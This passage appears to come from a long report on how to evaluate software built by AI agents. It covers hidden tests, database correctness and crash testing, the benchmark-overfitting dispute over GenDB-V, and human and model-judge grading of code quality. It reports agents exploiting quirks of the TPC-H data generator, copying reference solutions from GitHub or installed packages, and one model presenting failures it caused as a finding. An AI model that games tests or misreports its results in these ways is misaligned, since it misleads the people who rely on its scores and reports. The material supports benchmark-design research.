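The other results give a rough idea of where these limits lie. The largest gap on any task under 10,000 lines was 21 points. If the line passes through 20 points at 10,000 lines, it reaches 48 at 100,000 and 100 at about 7 million. It falls to zero at about 1,900 lines, so it can't hold for tasks of 1,000 lines. The true curve probably flattens well before 7 million lines, since some runs on tasks of 25,000 lines or more have already reached the maximum gap of 100 points. As more runs reach that maximum, the 90th percentile has less room to rise.

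Size itself may not be the cause, either. The long tasks have about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests, so each test has to represent far more of the program. The kernel has 36 visible tests for 110,000 lines. The gap might grow much more slowly if the number of visible tests grew with the program. A few tasks also have too few hidden tests for a precise score. One of the database tasks has 11, so each test is worth about nine percentage points.

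Zhao and colleagues partly tested this explanation by adding visible tests that combine features. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently do the work when the tests covered it. On the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More tests seem to help more when the agent has misunderstood what matters than when the combinations are hard to build.

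### Larger suites, later tests and proofs

Adding hidden tests may not correct a misleading score. A larger suite gives a more precise score and reveals rarer faults, but it can still miss a whole category of fault that nobody thought to test. Tests are easy to add to a benchmark like *ProgramBench*, because the original program supplies the right answer for any new input.

Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passes all of the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 test programs that the agents had used during development. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on their own compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs. For example, a C compiler should reject a program that passes three values to a function that takes two, but this one compiled it without reporting an error. The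 torture suite checks that valid programs work, so more tests of that kind wouldn't have exposed the fault.

The 83.3% also makes the compiler look better than it is. About half of the hidden tests, 150 of 299, came from the torture suite. The agents that built this compiler could see those tests, though other agents could not. Assuming the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two thirds of the other 149.

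Writing tests after the agent has submitted its program prevents the agent from memorising them. The lookup-table compiler, for example, would fail on a fresh set of random programs. The tester can also adapt the tests to whatever interface the agent chose, as E2EDevBench does, which matters a great deal for open-ended work. But the tests still need an oracle, and scores are harder to compare if the tests differ between programs. A tester who has seen the program may also write tests that are too easy on it or that concentrate on its weaknesses.

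One compromise is to decide what to check before seeing any program, then write the code that connects the tests to each program afterwards. For example, the rule against giving two customers the same compartment could apply to every locker database, even if each needed a different script to make reservations. Every program would be held to the same standard, although the scripts could still contain mistakes.

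Fresh tests also become less effective if they always have the same form. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, remarked in 2019 that an overnight run of a million Csmith programs had found no crashes or wrong translations in LLVM. LLVM presumably still had bugs, but few that Csmith's style of program could trigger.

Formal proof can cover every possible input instead of a sample. A programmer writes a precise statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program always does it. This can rule out failures too rare for any practical number of tests to find.

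Yang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that this works. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct, including the middle stage, which rewrites programs to make them faster. Csmith found middle-stage bugs in every other compiler but none in CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith couldn't find a wrong translation, despite six years of processor time.

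But earlier versions of CompCert did have bugs. Six were in the part that first reads a program, which the proof didn't cover. CompCert also sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof couldn't catch this error because its formal specification of the processor didn't include the limit. The next tool in the chain caught it.

A proof for the locker database would have the same limitation. Someone would first have to turn the brief into exact statements. That is feasible for the rule about compartment codes, though they would have to decide whether a code is still valid after the customer has opened the door. It is much harder for the requirement that the database still be suitable in five years. If the agent writes the statements itself, it could prove something true but too weak to be useful, and a person would have to read the statements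 to notice.

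## Grading a new database, worked through

A grader for the parcel-locker database can use checks written in advance, with only the connecting code changing from one design to the next. The checks are based on operations that any design must support, such as reserving a compartment, recording that a door has opened, finding a parcel and adding up a courier's deliveries. For each database, an engineer writes an adapter, a short program that carries out these operations the way the builder intended.

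Most of the brief can become checks in this way, but nearly every check needs a decision that the company hasn't made.

| What the company wants | A possible check | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for support staff and finance | Compare with an established database that has the same records | How to treat ties and rounding |
| Never two codes for one compartment | Make thousands of reservations at once and look for conflicts | When a code expires |
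| Door openings survive a crash | Cut the power at many different moments and look for missing records | Whether a destroyed disk counts as a crash |
| Losing a few battery readings is fine | Count the missing readings | How many "a few" is |
| Any parcel from the past 90 days within a second | Time searches among about 26 million parcels | Whether one search in a thousand may take longer |
| The nightly totals must not slow the lockers | Measure the lockers' waiting times with and without the report | How much delay matters |
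| Room for three times as many stations | Repeat the speed tests at about 1,560 updates a second | Whether the company would buy more servers by then |

### Checking the answers to queries

The easiest way to check the new database's query answers is to compare them with an established database's. The grader generates several months of made-up parcel data, loads it into both the new database and PostgreSQL, a mature open-source database, and runs the same queries on both.

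Some differences between the answers are legitimate. Suppose a support worker asks for a customer's 20 most recent parcels, and the 20th and 21st arrived in the same second. Either could appear in the list. *GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) defines the set of results that SQL permits for each query and accepts any of them. Their system, built at Cornell University, has AI agents write database engines and prove them correct.

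The established database can also be wrong. In one of Lao and Trummer's tests, version 26.08 of Umbra, a fast research database, returned an empty result for a query that had matches. The cause was a bug that could give 0 as the minimum of a group of positive numbers. DuckDB and GenDB-V agreed on a different answer, which Umbra also returned when it ran the query another way. A grader with Umbra as its only oracle could have failed a correct database, so using at least two oracles is worthwhile.

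If the new database accepts SQL, the grader can also use SQLancer, a family of tools that generate random tables and queries and check the answers without a second database. One method splits a table, say of parcels, into three groups using a condition such as "heavier than 5 kg". In SQL, the condition can be true, false or, if a parcel's weight wasn't recorded, unknown. Every parcel belongs to exactly one group, so if the table has 1,000 parcels and the queries for the three groups return 300, 640 and 50, the database has left out ten parcels.

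Another method looks for errors in the optimiser, the part of a database that finds a fast way to run each query. The tool queries the database for all parcels heavier than 5 kg, which the database may answer by using an index. It then has the database evaluate the condition for every parcel and counts how often it is true. The optimiser can do little to speed up the second version, so if the count differs from the number of parcels the first query returned, the optimiser has usually made an error in the first. SQLancer can also pick a row at random, write a condition that the row satisfies, and check that a query with that condition returns the row.

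Generated queries find bugs even in mature software. Lao and Trummer cite 196 bugs, including 140 logic bugs, that SQLancer++, a recent member of the family, found in 18 database systems. They also mention a PostgreSQL bug that had existed for 20 years when a different tool found it. An AI-written database that fails a few such tests may therefore be no worse than the ones people already rely on. A fair grader would run the same tests on an established database for comparison.

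### Two customers, one compartment

A database that gives one user correct answers may still fail when two users act at once. An isolation guarantee limits how concurrent transactions can affect each other. Serializable isolation, a particularly strict form, requires the same outcome as running the transactions one after another in some order.

Without enough isolation, two customers can receive codes for the same compartment.

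| Step | Anna's app | Ben's app | Compartment 17 in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that it is free | | Free |
| 2 | | Reads that it is free | Free |
| 3 | Reserves it and shows code 4417 | | Anna's |
| 4 | | Reserves it and shows code 9052 | Ben's |

Ben's reservation overwrites Anna's, an error known as a lost update. The database then shows one owner for the compartment, so a grader that inspected only the final contents would find nothing wrong. The Calendly clones that let two people book the same slot may well have failed in a similar way.

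The grader therefore has to record what each client saw. Jepsen, a testing project that the engineer Kyle Kingsbury started in 2013, works roughly as follows:

1. Start the database on several servers and have many clients send it transactions.
2. Cause faults during the run, such as cutting the network between servers, stopping a process or changing a clock.
3. Record when each request began and ended and what the database returned. This record is the history.
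4. Search the history for anomalies, meaning results that the promised level of isolation rules out.

For the last step, a checker can draw an arrow from one transaction to another whenever the first must have come earlier. Anna's app and Ben's app both read compartment 17 as free, so each transaction must have come before the other's reservation. The arrows form a loop, so no serial order could have produced this history. The checker can find this anomaly without information about who should have got the compartment.

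This works best when the history shows the order of the writes. If each write replaces the last one, a later read doesn't show what was there before. Jepsen's tests therefore often have clients append unique numbers to a list. A read of 3, 8, 5 then shows the order in which those three writes took effect. For the locker database, the adapter might keep a list of every reservation made for each compartment.

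Timeouts complicate the search. If the connection fails just after Anna's app asks for a compartment, the app can't determine whether the reservation went through, so the checker has to allow for both possibilities. The brief doesn't specify whether lockers should keep working when the servers lose contact, so the grader shouldn't penalise a database for refusing reservations then, but it can still penalise duplicate codes. Even a long run can miss anomalies that appear only when two requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other.

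### Crashing the database on purpose

The grader can test whether door openings survive by causing a crash, which is called crash injection. It sends door openings to the database and keeps a list, on another machine, of those the database has confirmed. It then stops the database, restarts it and looks for every opening on the list. An opening the database hadn't confirmed may be present or absent, but it must not be partly recorded.

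The grader needs a simulated disk that can discard whatever the database hasn't explicitly saved, because stopping the program isn't a strong enough test. Operating systems usually hold newly written data in memory before saving it to disk, and that data survives if only the database program stops. A database that never made the operating system save its data could pass a test that only stops the program, then lose confirmed door openings in a power cut.

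A simulated disk also makes the search more thorough. It can record every write in a short run and then recreate the disk as it stood after each one. A run with 1,000 writes has 1,001 possible crash points, including the one before the first write, and the grader can restart the database from each of them. Real disks may save writes in a different order from the one in which the database issued them, which creates far more possible disk states than anyone could test. The grader should also crash the database while it is recovering from an earlier crash, since power failures often come close together.

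### Speed and the TPC-H benchmark

The speed test for the lockers is the evening rush on the busiest day before Christmas, with about 520 updates a second for four hours. The grader can replay it, start the finance report partway through, and measure how long the lockers wait. The wait for the slowest one request in a thousand is a better measure than the average, which would hide most problems. If the report froze every locker for 30 seconds, the average wait over the four hours would rise by only about 0.03 seconds.

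TPC-H is the usual benchmark for reports like the finance team's. It comes from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that writes rules for testing databases. Its data describes an imaginary wholesale business with customers, orders, parts and suppliers. A public program called dbgen generates the data, and the tester chooses the approximate size in gigabytes by setting the scale factor. The database then has to answer 22 queries. Each is a template with blanks for values such as dates and regions, so the tester can change those values but not the kind of question.

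An official TPC-H score combines the speed for a single user with the speed for several at once. Research papers usually just time the benchmark's 22 queries. Timing them would be a reasonable test of the nightly totals, but it doesn't cover thousands of lockers making small changes at the same time.

### What the checks leave out

A database could pass all these checks and still be one that the company's five developers hate. The adapter hides much of the problem. If a builder stores each parcel as a stream of events, working out where a parcel is now may take 40 lines of awkward code. The engineer writes those lines once, in the adapter, and every test then runs smoothly, but the developers would have to write something similar for each new feature. Whether the data model suits them depends on what they will want to build, which no test of the current requirements covers.

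The checks also leave out most of the work of handling a problem at night. Someone has to notice that a disk is filling up, understand the error messages, restore a backup and install a security update without closing 4,000 locker stations. A grader can time the restore, but it can't easily test whether a tired person would find the right command.

A load test can check only the growth part of the five-year requirement. Over five years the company might also enter a country with different privacy laws, add refrigerated compartments or lose the one developer who understands the storage code. A benchmark could introduce changes like these after delivery and measure how much work they take, but its designer would have to guess which ones matter.

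### Engines built for known queries

Two research groups have had agents build analytical databases, for which speed and correct answers are most of what matters. These databases don't handle reservations, so Anna and Ben's problem doesn't arise.

In *Bespoke OLAP*, a project led from the Technical University of Darmstadt, the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.7. On TPC-H at scale factor 20, their engine ran the whole workload on a single thread in 4.4 seconds, compared with 31.9 for Umbra and 49.2 for DuckDB. On CEB, a set of queries about real film data, a second engine took 0.4 seconds, Umbra 4.1 and DuckDB 19.5. The paper's introduction gives the cost as a few dollars, but the measured costs were $276 and $303, and each engine took 10 to 30 hours to build.

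Much of the gain came from how the agents arranged the data. The TPC-H engine was 5.2 times as fast as DuckDB when they had to keep the data in plain columns, and about 12 times as fast when they designed their own storage. For example, the agents sorted the order lines by shipping date, so a query about one month could skip most of the table. They also stored each line's discounted price, which saved a multiplication in the busiest part of 13 queries.

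GenDB-V adds proof. The previous difficulty with proofs was that someone had to turn the requirements into exact statements, but a SQL query already is one. Ordinary software, outside the agent's control, translates each query template $Q$ into a mathematical description of its permitted results. The agent must then prove that for every valid database $D$ and every allowed set of values $p$,

$$E(B(D), p) \in \mathrm{Permitted}(Q, p, D),$$

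where $B$ is the agent's code for storing the data and $E$ is its code for answering the query. The only exception is that the engine may report that a number has grown too large for it to handle. A separate proof shows that the stored form keeps all the original data.

Proofs take a lot of work, so the agents first try several designs without them and then write proofs only for the fastest. Lao and Trummer used Claude Opus 5.5. They tested the engines on TPC-H at scale factor 100 and on SEC-EDGAR, a newer set of six query templates about company accounts that models are less likely to have seen in training.

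| Engine | Workload | Speed relative to DuckDB | Speed relative to Umbra | Cost to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke OLAP | TPC-H | 11.2× | 7.2× | $276 |
| Bespoke OLAP | CEB | 45.3× | 9.6× | $303 |
| GenDB-V, storage designed by agents | TPC-H | 51.6× | 22.0× | $1,868 |
| GenDB-V, storage designed by agents | SEC-EDGAR | 61.3× | 28.3× | $442 |
| GenDB-V, plain columns, final version | TPC-H | 5.7× | 2.2× | $3,219 |
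| GenDB-V, general-purpose | TPC-H | 2.2–4.0× | 1.2–1.8× | $2,833, for both workloads |
| GenDB-V, general-purpose | SEC-EDGAR | 2.4–5.0× | 1.1–2.1× | (included above) |

The last two rows are closest to the kind of new database the locker company wants. The general-purpose engine accepts any query in a fairly large subset of SQL, and its lead over Umbra is small. It beat Umbra in 41 of 66 combinations of TPC-H query and thread count. That is still impressive for a formally verified engine that cost $2,833, but it is far from 22 times as fast.

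The averages also differ. The figures for the specialised GenDB-V engines are geometric means, in which a short query counts as much as a long one. If one of 22 queries becomes 226 times as fast, the mean rises by 28%, however little time that query originally took. By total time on 32 threads, the engine with its own storage was 12 times as fast as Umbra on TPC-H.

### Neumann's objection

The first version of the GenDB-V paper appeared at the start of November 2026 with a title that began "Stop Handcrafting Your Engine!" Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, answered on November 7 in Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026). Overfitting here means tuning a program so closely to a benchmark that its score no longer predicts how the program performs elsewhere.

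Neumann began with a limit set by the hardware. At scale factor 10, the 22 queries read about 15 gigabytes of compressed data. The memory of the desktop machine in the example delivers 54 gigabytes a second, so reading the data takes at least

$$\frac{15\ \text{GB}}{54\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.28\ \text{seconds}.$$

Umbra runs all 22 queries in about 0.54 seconds on that machine. An engine that read the same data could therefore be at most about twice as fast. To be 22 times as fast, it would have to finish in 0.025 seconds, and the memory could deliver only about 1.3 gigabytes in that time.

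The measurements may still be right. Lao and Trummer used a different machine and more data, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. The engine must be reading much less data than Umbra does, and Neumann found out how by looking at the code. The agents had designed extra data structures for most of the queries and built them while loading the data. Query 2, for example, returns the first 100 suppliers that meet certain conditions, in order of account balance. The engine keeps a list of suppliers already sorted by balance and goes down it until it has 100, which takes 0.7 milliseconds.

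Lao and Trummer banned stored query results and precomputed totals, and their audit found no violations. The supplier list complies because it stores only an ordering, with no answers. A good database administrator might well create a similar index for a query that people run all day, but DuckDB and Umbra ran with their default settings and no such index. A comparison with copies of DuckDB and Umbra that an expert had tuned for the same 22 queries would show how much of the gain comes from having agents write a new engine.

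The engines with plain columns had no extra structures, and their smaller gains looked more plausible to Neumann. The code for query 18 turned out to contain knowledge of dbgen, however. This program gives customer number $k$ the $k$th row, so the engine could go straight there without searching. Order numbers follow a stranger pattern, in which dbgen uses 8 numbers and then skips 24. The agent had worked out the formula for that too. It gives the position of order $k$, counting from zero, as

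$$8\left\lfloor \frac{k}{32} \right\rfloor + (k \bmod 32) - 1.$$

Order 33, for instance, is at position 8. The engine looks there, checks that it has found order 33, and if not, falls back on a slow search. This check makes the answer right for any data, which allows the proof to succeed. With data from dbgen the slow search never runs, so the benchmark never measures it. Neumann expected that deleting a single row could trigger the slow search.

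People did similar things before AI agents did. *Fair Benchmarking Considered Difficult* (Raasveldt, Holanda and colleagues, 2018) describes a paper at a leading conference that compared a prototype with a real database. The prototype hard-coded details of TPC-H's first query, including the number of groups in the answer.

Neumann has an obvious interest in how Umbra compares, but Jiale Lao, one of GenDB-V's two creators, agreed with the observations in a comment on the Database Architects post. Lao considers it fair for an engine to use a property that its own storage creates, or one that the customer declares and the system checks, but not an accident of the data generator. Lao promised to stop the agents from using such accidents. According to Foma, an AI agent that wrote about the dispute in *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), Lao also conceded that the paper's original title described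 a possible future as if it were already here. The revised paper has a different title.

### The retirement of TPC-D

TPC-H exists because an earlier benchmark failed in a similar way. The TPC introduced TPC-D in 1995 to represent analysts who ask a database unplanned questions. Shanley, the TPC's administrator, reported in *TPC Benchmark Status* (1999) that by March of that year the times for several queries had "plunged nearly to zero". Database companies had released products that could build tables of totals in advance and use them automatically, so most of the work took place while the data was loading, before the clock started.

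The new products helped customers who knew in advance which questions they would ask, and the TPC partly credited TPC-D for their development. But the benchmark could no longer measure how a database handled questions it hadn't been set up to answer.

The members voted to replace it with two benchmarks that used the same data. TPC-R, for regular business reports, allowed databases to prepare answers in advance. TPC-H, for unplanned questions, ruled out structures that compute the answers at loading time, as Shanley explained in May 1999. But its 22 queries have been public ever since, so a builder can still prepare for them in other ways. Neumann complains that most people who publish unofficial TPC-H results ignore its rules.

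Bespoke OLAP and the specialised GenDB-V engines serve the kind of workload TPC-R was designed to measure. The case for them is that many companies run the same reports every day with only the dates changed, and a general-purpose database is slower because it supports flexibility these reports don't use. Until recently, few companies could justify building an engine for their own workload. If agents can build one for a few hundred dollars, many more could, and they could run their other queries on DuckDB or Umbra. Lao describes the two kinds of engine as complementary.

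That is a reasonable argument for a company with huge reports. The locker company probably wouldn't gain much, since an ordinary analytical database could add up 8.6 million deliveries in a few seconds. Its analysts might also start asking new questions. Specialists at a TPC meeting in 1999 said this was typical, because each answer prompts another question.

The dbgen formula is harder to defend than the tables of totals were. Customers could use those tables on their own data, but the formula works only on data that dbgen numbered, which no customer has.

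### What happened when the data changed

The revised GenDB-V paper tests Neumann's prediction. Lao and Trummer had agents invent valid databases that would slow down their own plain-column engines. The agents built 86 of these. The researchers also prepared 29 databases that the agents never saw, with changes such as deleted rows, a different row order and a few customers who placed most of the orders.

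Lao and Trummer call a run very slow if it takes more than a second and over ten times as long as the fastest system, or if it reaches the time limit. The original code was very slow in 79% of runs on the attack databases and 24% of runs on the unseen ones. Several kinds of change, even at the first and smallest level, raised its average time from 24 milliseconds to between half a second and 7.4 seconds, and larger changes added little more time. This is what one would expect if a shortcut either applies or doesn't.

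The agents then rewrote the code to handle the attack databases, which cost another $1,934. The new version had no very slow runs on either set of databases and was only 8% slower on the original data. It finished all the runs on the unseen databases in 141 seconds, compared with 3,443 for Umbra and 4,018 for DuckDB. Five runs of one query accounted for about 3,000 seconds of each of those two totals. Without those five runs, the new version would still be about three times as fast as Umbra.

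So the agents could write code that was both fast and robust, but they did so only after someone measured robustness. This is encouraging for benchmark writers. It also suggests that the builder may neglect whatever the locker database's grader leaves out.

The tests on unseen databases used new data but kept the same queries. *The engine knew the row numbers* reports that Neumann thinks a benchmark can survive optimisation by agents only if the builder doesn't know the workload in advance and the data changes over time. Lao has proposed a test that would meet the first condition. Once the agents had finished an engine, nobody could change it, and a separate agent would then write new queries. So far, the general-purpose engine's results come from the same queries the agents used to tune it, and Lao and Trummer haven't yet applied the attack method to it. Its small lead over Umbra could shrink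 or disappear on other queries.

### Tested engines with wrong answers

Bespoke OLAP relied on testing instead of proof. Its pipeline compared each query's answers with DuckDB's, using many values and several smaller versions of the data. This comparison is more careful than the one the locker grader would use, and it still missed a lot.

Lao and Trummer generated new engines with the project's maintained software, read the code and looked for assumptions that valid data could break. They got the engines to return wrong answers for 16 of 28 query templates. One piece of code could handle at most 64 lines in an order, so they gave it an order with 70. Other code used number types too small to hold some valid prices, or assumed that no two countries shared a name.

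Some of these cases are far-fetched. Another input was a negative year, for which no company reports accounts, and a customer might accept an engine that fails on one. But two of the failures needed no specially constructed data. They occurred on the original SEC-EDGAR database, with nothing in the output to warn the user. One query returned 21 rows instead of 22 when given a currency that the tests hadn't tried. Another returned 308,064 rows when given a threshold outside the usual range, while DuckDB and Umbra both returned 273,779.

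The locker grader could reduce this risk by varying the data as well as the questions. The data should include a parcel with hundreds of status changes, a station with no parcels, and a courier whose name contains an apostrophe. Whoever writes these cases will find better ones by reading the builder's code first, as Lao and Trummer did.

A proof of correctness would have prevented the wrong answers, but a database that is proved correct can still be too slow to use. The GenDB-V agents started their general-purpose engine from a simple interpreter that was already proved correct for every supported query. On about a gigabyte of TPC-H data, that interpreter finished only 2 of the 22 queries within a minute each. A benchmark that checked only answers and set no time limit would have given it full marks.

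These projects provide no evidence about lost data. Bespoke OLAP's main experiments kept everything in memory, and GenDB-V's engines read from storage that doesn't change while they run. The Darmstadt team describes databases that handle many small changes at once as a further problem, because they must guarantee consistency and isolation. The locker company would need those guarantees from the first day.

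## Judging design and code quality

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line program that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and then extended seven times as new requirements arrived. At first the agent used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth version it had replaced this with its own loop, where seven options each had a nearly identical pair of branches, and the main function had grown from 38 lines to 240. Most programmers would have written those branches once. The repetition doesn't change how the program behaves, so a behavioural test can't detect it.

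Such tests don't measure how a program divides up its work, how easily another person can follow it, how much effort the next change will take, or whether it meets client needs that nobody wrote a test for. Someone can grade these qualities by reading the code, scoring it against written criteria, or changing the program to see how hard that is.

### Asking the people who maintain the code

In August 2025, METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests and passed all of a task's tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

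Eleven of the 15 patches had already failed the tests, so that result is less bad than it sounds. The other four passed but lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and one didn't do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. It calls the estimates very rough.

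METR's staff don't maintain either project, so METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest for a second study in March 2026. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches without telling the reviewers who had written each patch.

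The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally merged all of them. They thought most of the rejected patches were close, since they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's merge rate by it. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and got their patches accepted on about 23%.

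The adjustment rests on just 47 patches, so the true human rate could easily be 55% or 81%. The gap would then be about 16 or 30 points, respectively, so it remains under any reasonable baseline. METR also expressed the difference in time horizons, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Both figures are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

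The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the problem, so part of the gap consists of ordinary bugs that the tests missed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected most of the additional passing patches for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than the Claude models of the time.

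METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents, since all four passing patches in the earlier study lacked tests. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim to have found a lasting limit on what models can do. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and all five models are now old.

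Each patch went to one reviewer, so we can't tell from the study how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where a single person did all the reviews. Pytest's larger gap may be due to higher standards in the project as a whole or to that reviewer's own standards.

Human review is also slow. The study needed about 340 reviews, which would take 85 hours at 15 minutes each, and a new model would need another round. By comparison, running all of SWE-bench Verified's tests on a new model costs a few hundred dollars. Review doesn't prevent cheating either. In several runs of the August study, the agent found the human solution on GitHub. METR excluded these runs, but a maintainer who saw a copy of the project's own patch would probably have liked it.

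### Grading office work by hand

A small patch shows little about how an agent handles a loosely defined job. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 loosely defined tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It marked each result against a list of criteria, using the standard it expects of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

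In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They regard a score of 65% as a failed task because somebody would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automated test might have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the report had the right sections.

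Newer models did no better on the strictest measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading can evidently distinguish models that score about the same on automated benchmarks.

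Epoch had removed one task, basic chart-making, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing it keeps the test useful, but the result that "none met the standard" applies only to the remaining tasks.

Only some of this work involves writing code, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. If the same is true of software projects, an agent's ability to write a database is weaker evidence of its ability to choose one than a client might hope. The standard is also that of a single employer, and another research group might accept a chart that Epoch considers cluttered.

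Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more work than most benchmarks. An agent can also earn most of the points on easy items and still miss the purpose of the task, as it can when scored by the share of tests passed. Hong and colleagues suspect something like this happened on its own, since models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

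### Criteria that models apply

People can't review every run of every new model, so benchmark authors increasingly use language models as graders. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (January 2026) argues that grading criteria based only on the task description are often too vague because they miss the project's own conventions. Its method has an agent explore the codebase before writing the criteria. This should help with grading patches, but a database built from scratch has no existing codebase to explore, so its criteria would have to come from the brief.

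Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) is the most developed attempt to combine tests with model judges. Its 100 tasks come from recent pull requests to 12 open-source projects, and some tasks draw on several pull requests. Snorkel AI keeps half of the tasks private. The task descriptions are short and informal. One sample bug report is 549 characters long, while a SWE-Bench Pro sample that Snorkel AI compares it with is 5,888.

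Short requests leave room for different designs. One task is to let Harbor, a program for running tests on agents, handle jobs with several steps. The original developer had Harbor look for a folder named "steps", but "phases" would have worked just as well. To allow for such choices, Snorkel AI grades new features in stages:

1. Before anyone sees the agent's code, an expert describes what to check, for example that the steps run in order.
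2. A second agent reads the submitted code and writes test scripts that carry out those checks on it.
3. A model reviews the scripts and can ask for changes.
4. The scripts run as ordinary tests, with no model involved.

The locker grader would work in much the same way, with a model instead of an engineer writing the adapter. Snorkel AI first assumed that a good coding agent could write the tests from a single prompt, but the agents got them wrong in many different ways. The current version must always pass the reference solution and always fail an empty one before a task enters the benchmark. It adds a median of 11% to the running time and 6% to the token cost.

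A solution that passes these tests counts as a "basic solve". A "tasteful solve" must also meet the task's criteria, avoid bloat, follow the project's habits and compare reasonably well with the expert's solution. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the code's quality and its fit with the project, and Snorkel AI averages their scores. The models don't apply a universal style guide, so new code may leave functions undocumented if the project does. The pass mark is low. Any score above 2 out of 5 passes, which Henry Ehrenberg, the benchmark's lead researcher, compares to any grade above a D.

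Many working solutions still fail on design and code quality. The following figures come from Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* leaderboard in late November 2026. The last column divides the tasteful rate by the basic rate.

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that are tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
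| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 49.5% | 27.4% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest basic rate, but two models score higher when taste is counted. The last column also suggests that quality has improved along with correctness, if the judges assess it accurately.

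Agents have found ways to cheat here too. Snorkel AI blocks access to GitHub, but agents can still install published packages, so an agent could install the project's own package, unpack it and copy the code. The leaderboard excludes five of the 100 tasks because a top model got around them in this or a similar way. Copying would work especially well against the judges because they compare each solution with the same code the agent copied.

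### How far the judges agree with experts

*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that the judges are in line with human experts, but gives no figure for the agreement. It also reports that moving from one judge to two lowered scores by about 4% and made verdicts more consistent when the judges saw the same patch again. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because two judges can agree every time and both be wrong.

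The closest available figures are for complex professional work, not code. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of unsigned notes, reports that an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and that the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The notes suggest that automated grading may therefore often be good enough. That may be right, but if the graders were choosing the better of two pieces of work, chance agreement would be 50%, and both rates would be only moderately above it.

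Model judges may also favour their own output or that of related models. The grader in those notes used GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when grading work by capable OpenAI models. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. RAND, a research organisation, lists bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts among the known problems of model judges, especially in specialised fields.

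Using one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI doesn't remove this bias. It could give both companies a smaller advantage over other companies, and their models hold the top nine places on the leaderboard. Gemini 4 Argon is tenth for tasteful solves, although it has a higher basic rate than five of the nine models above it. However, the two judges rejected more than half of the working solutions from GPT-5.4, which is itself one of the judges. That would be surprising if the judges strongly favoured themselves. Adding a judge from a third company would be an easy way to test this further.

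Testing model judges properly requires expert verdicts to compare them with. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each on whether one answer met one criterion. They used these verdicts to build cheaper judges with less bias towards their own output. METR's 296 maintainer reviews could serve the same purpose for code. Researchers could show a model judge the same patches and count how often it agreed with the maintainers. Perfect agreement is unlikely, because the maintainers themselves rejected a third of the patches their projects had once accepted.

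Even a reliable version of this judge wouldn't transfer directly to the locker database, because its scores depend on an existing codebase and an expert's solution, which a new project doesn't have.

### Making the agent live with its own code

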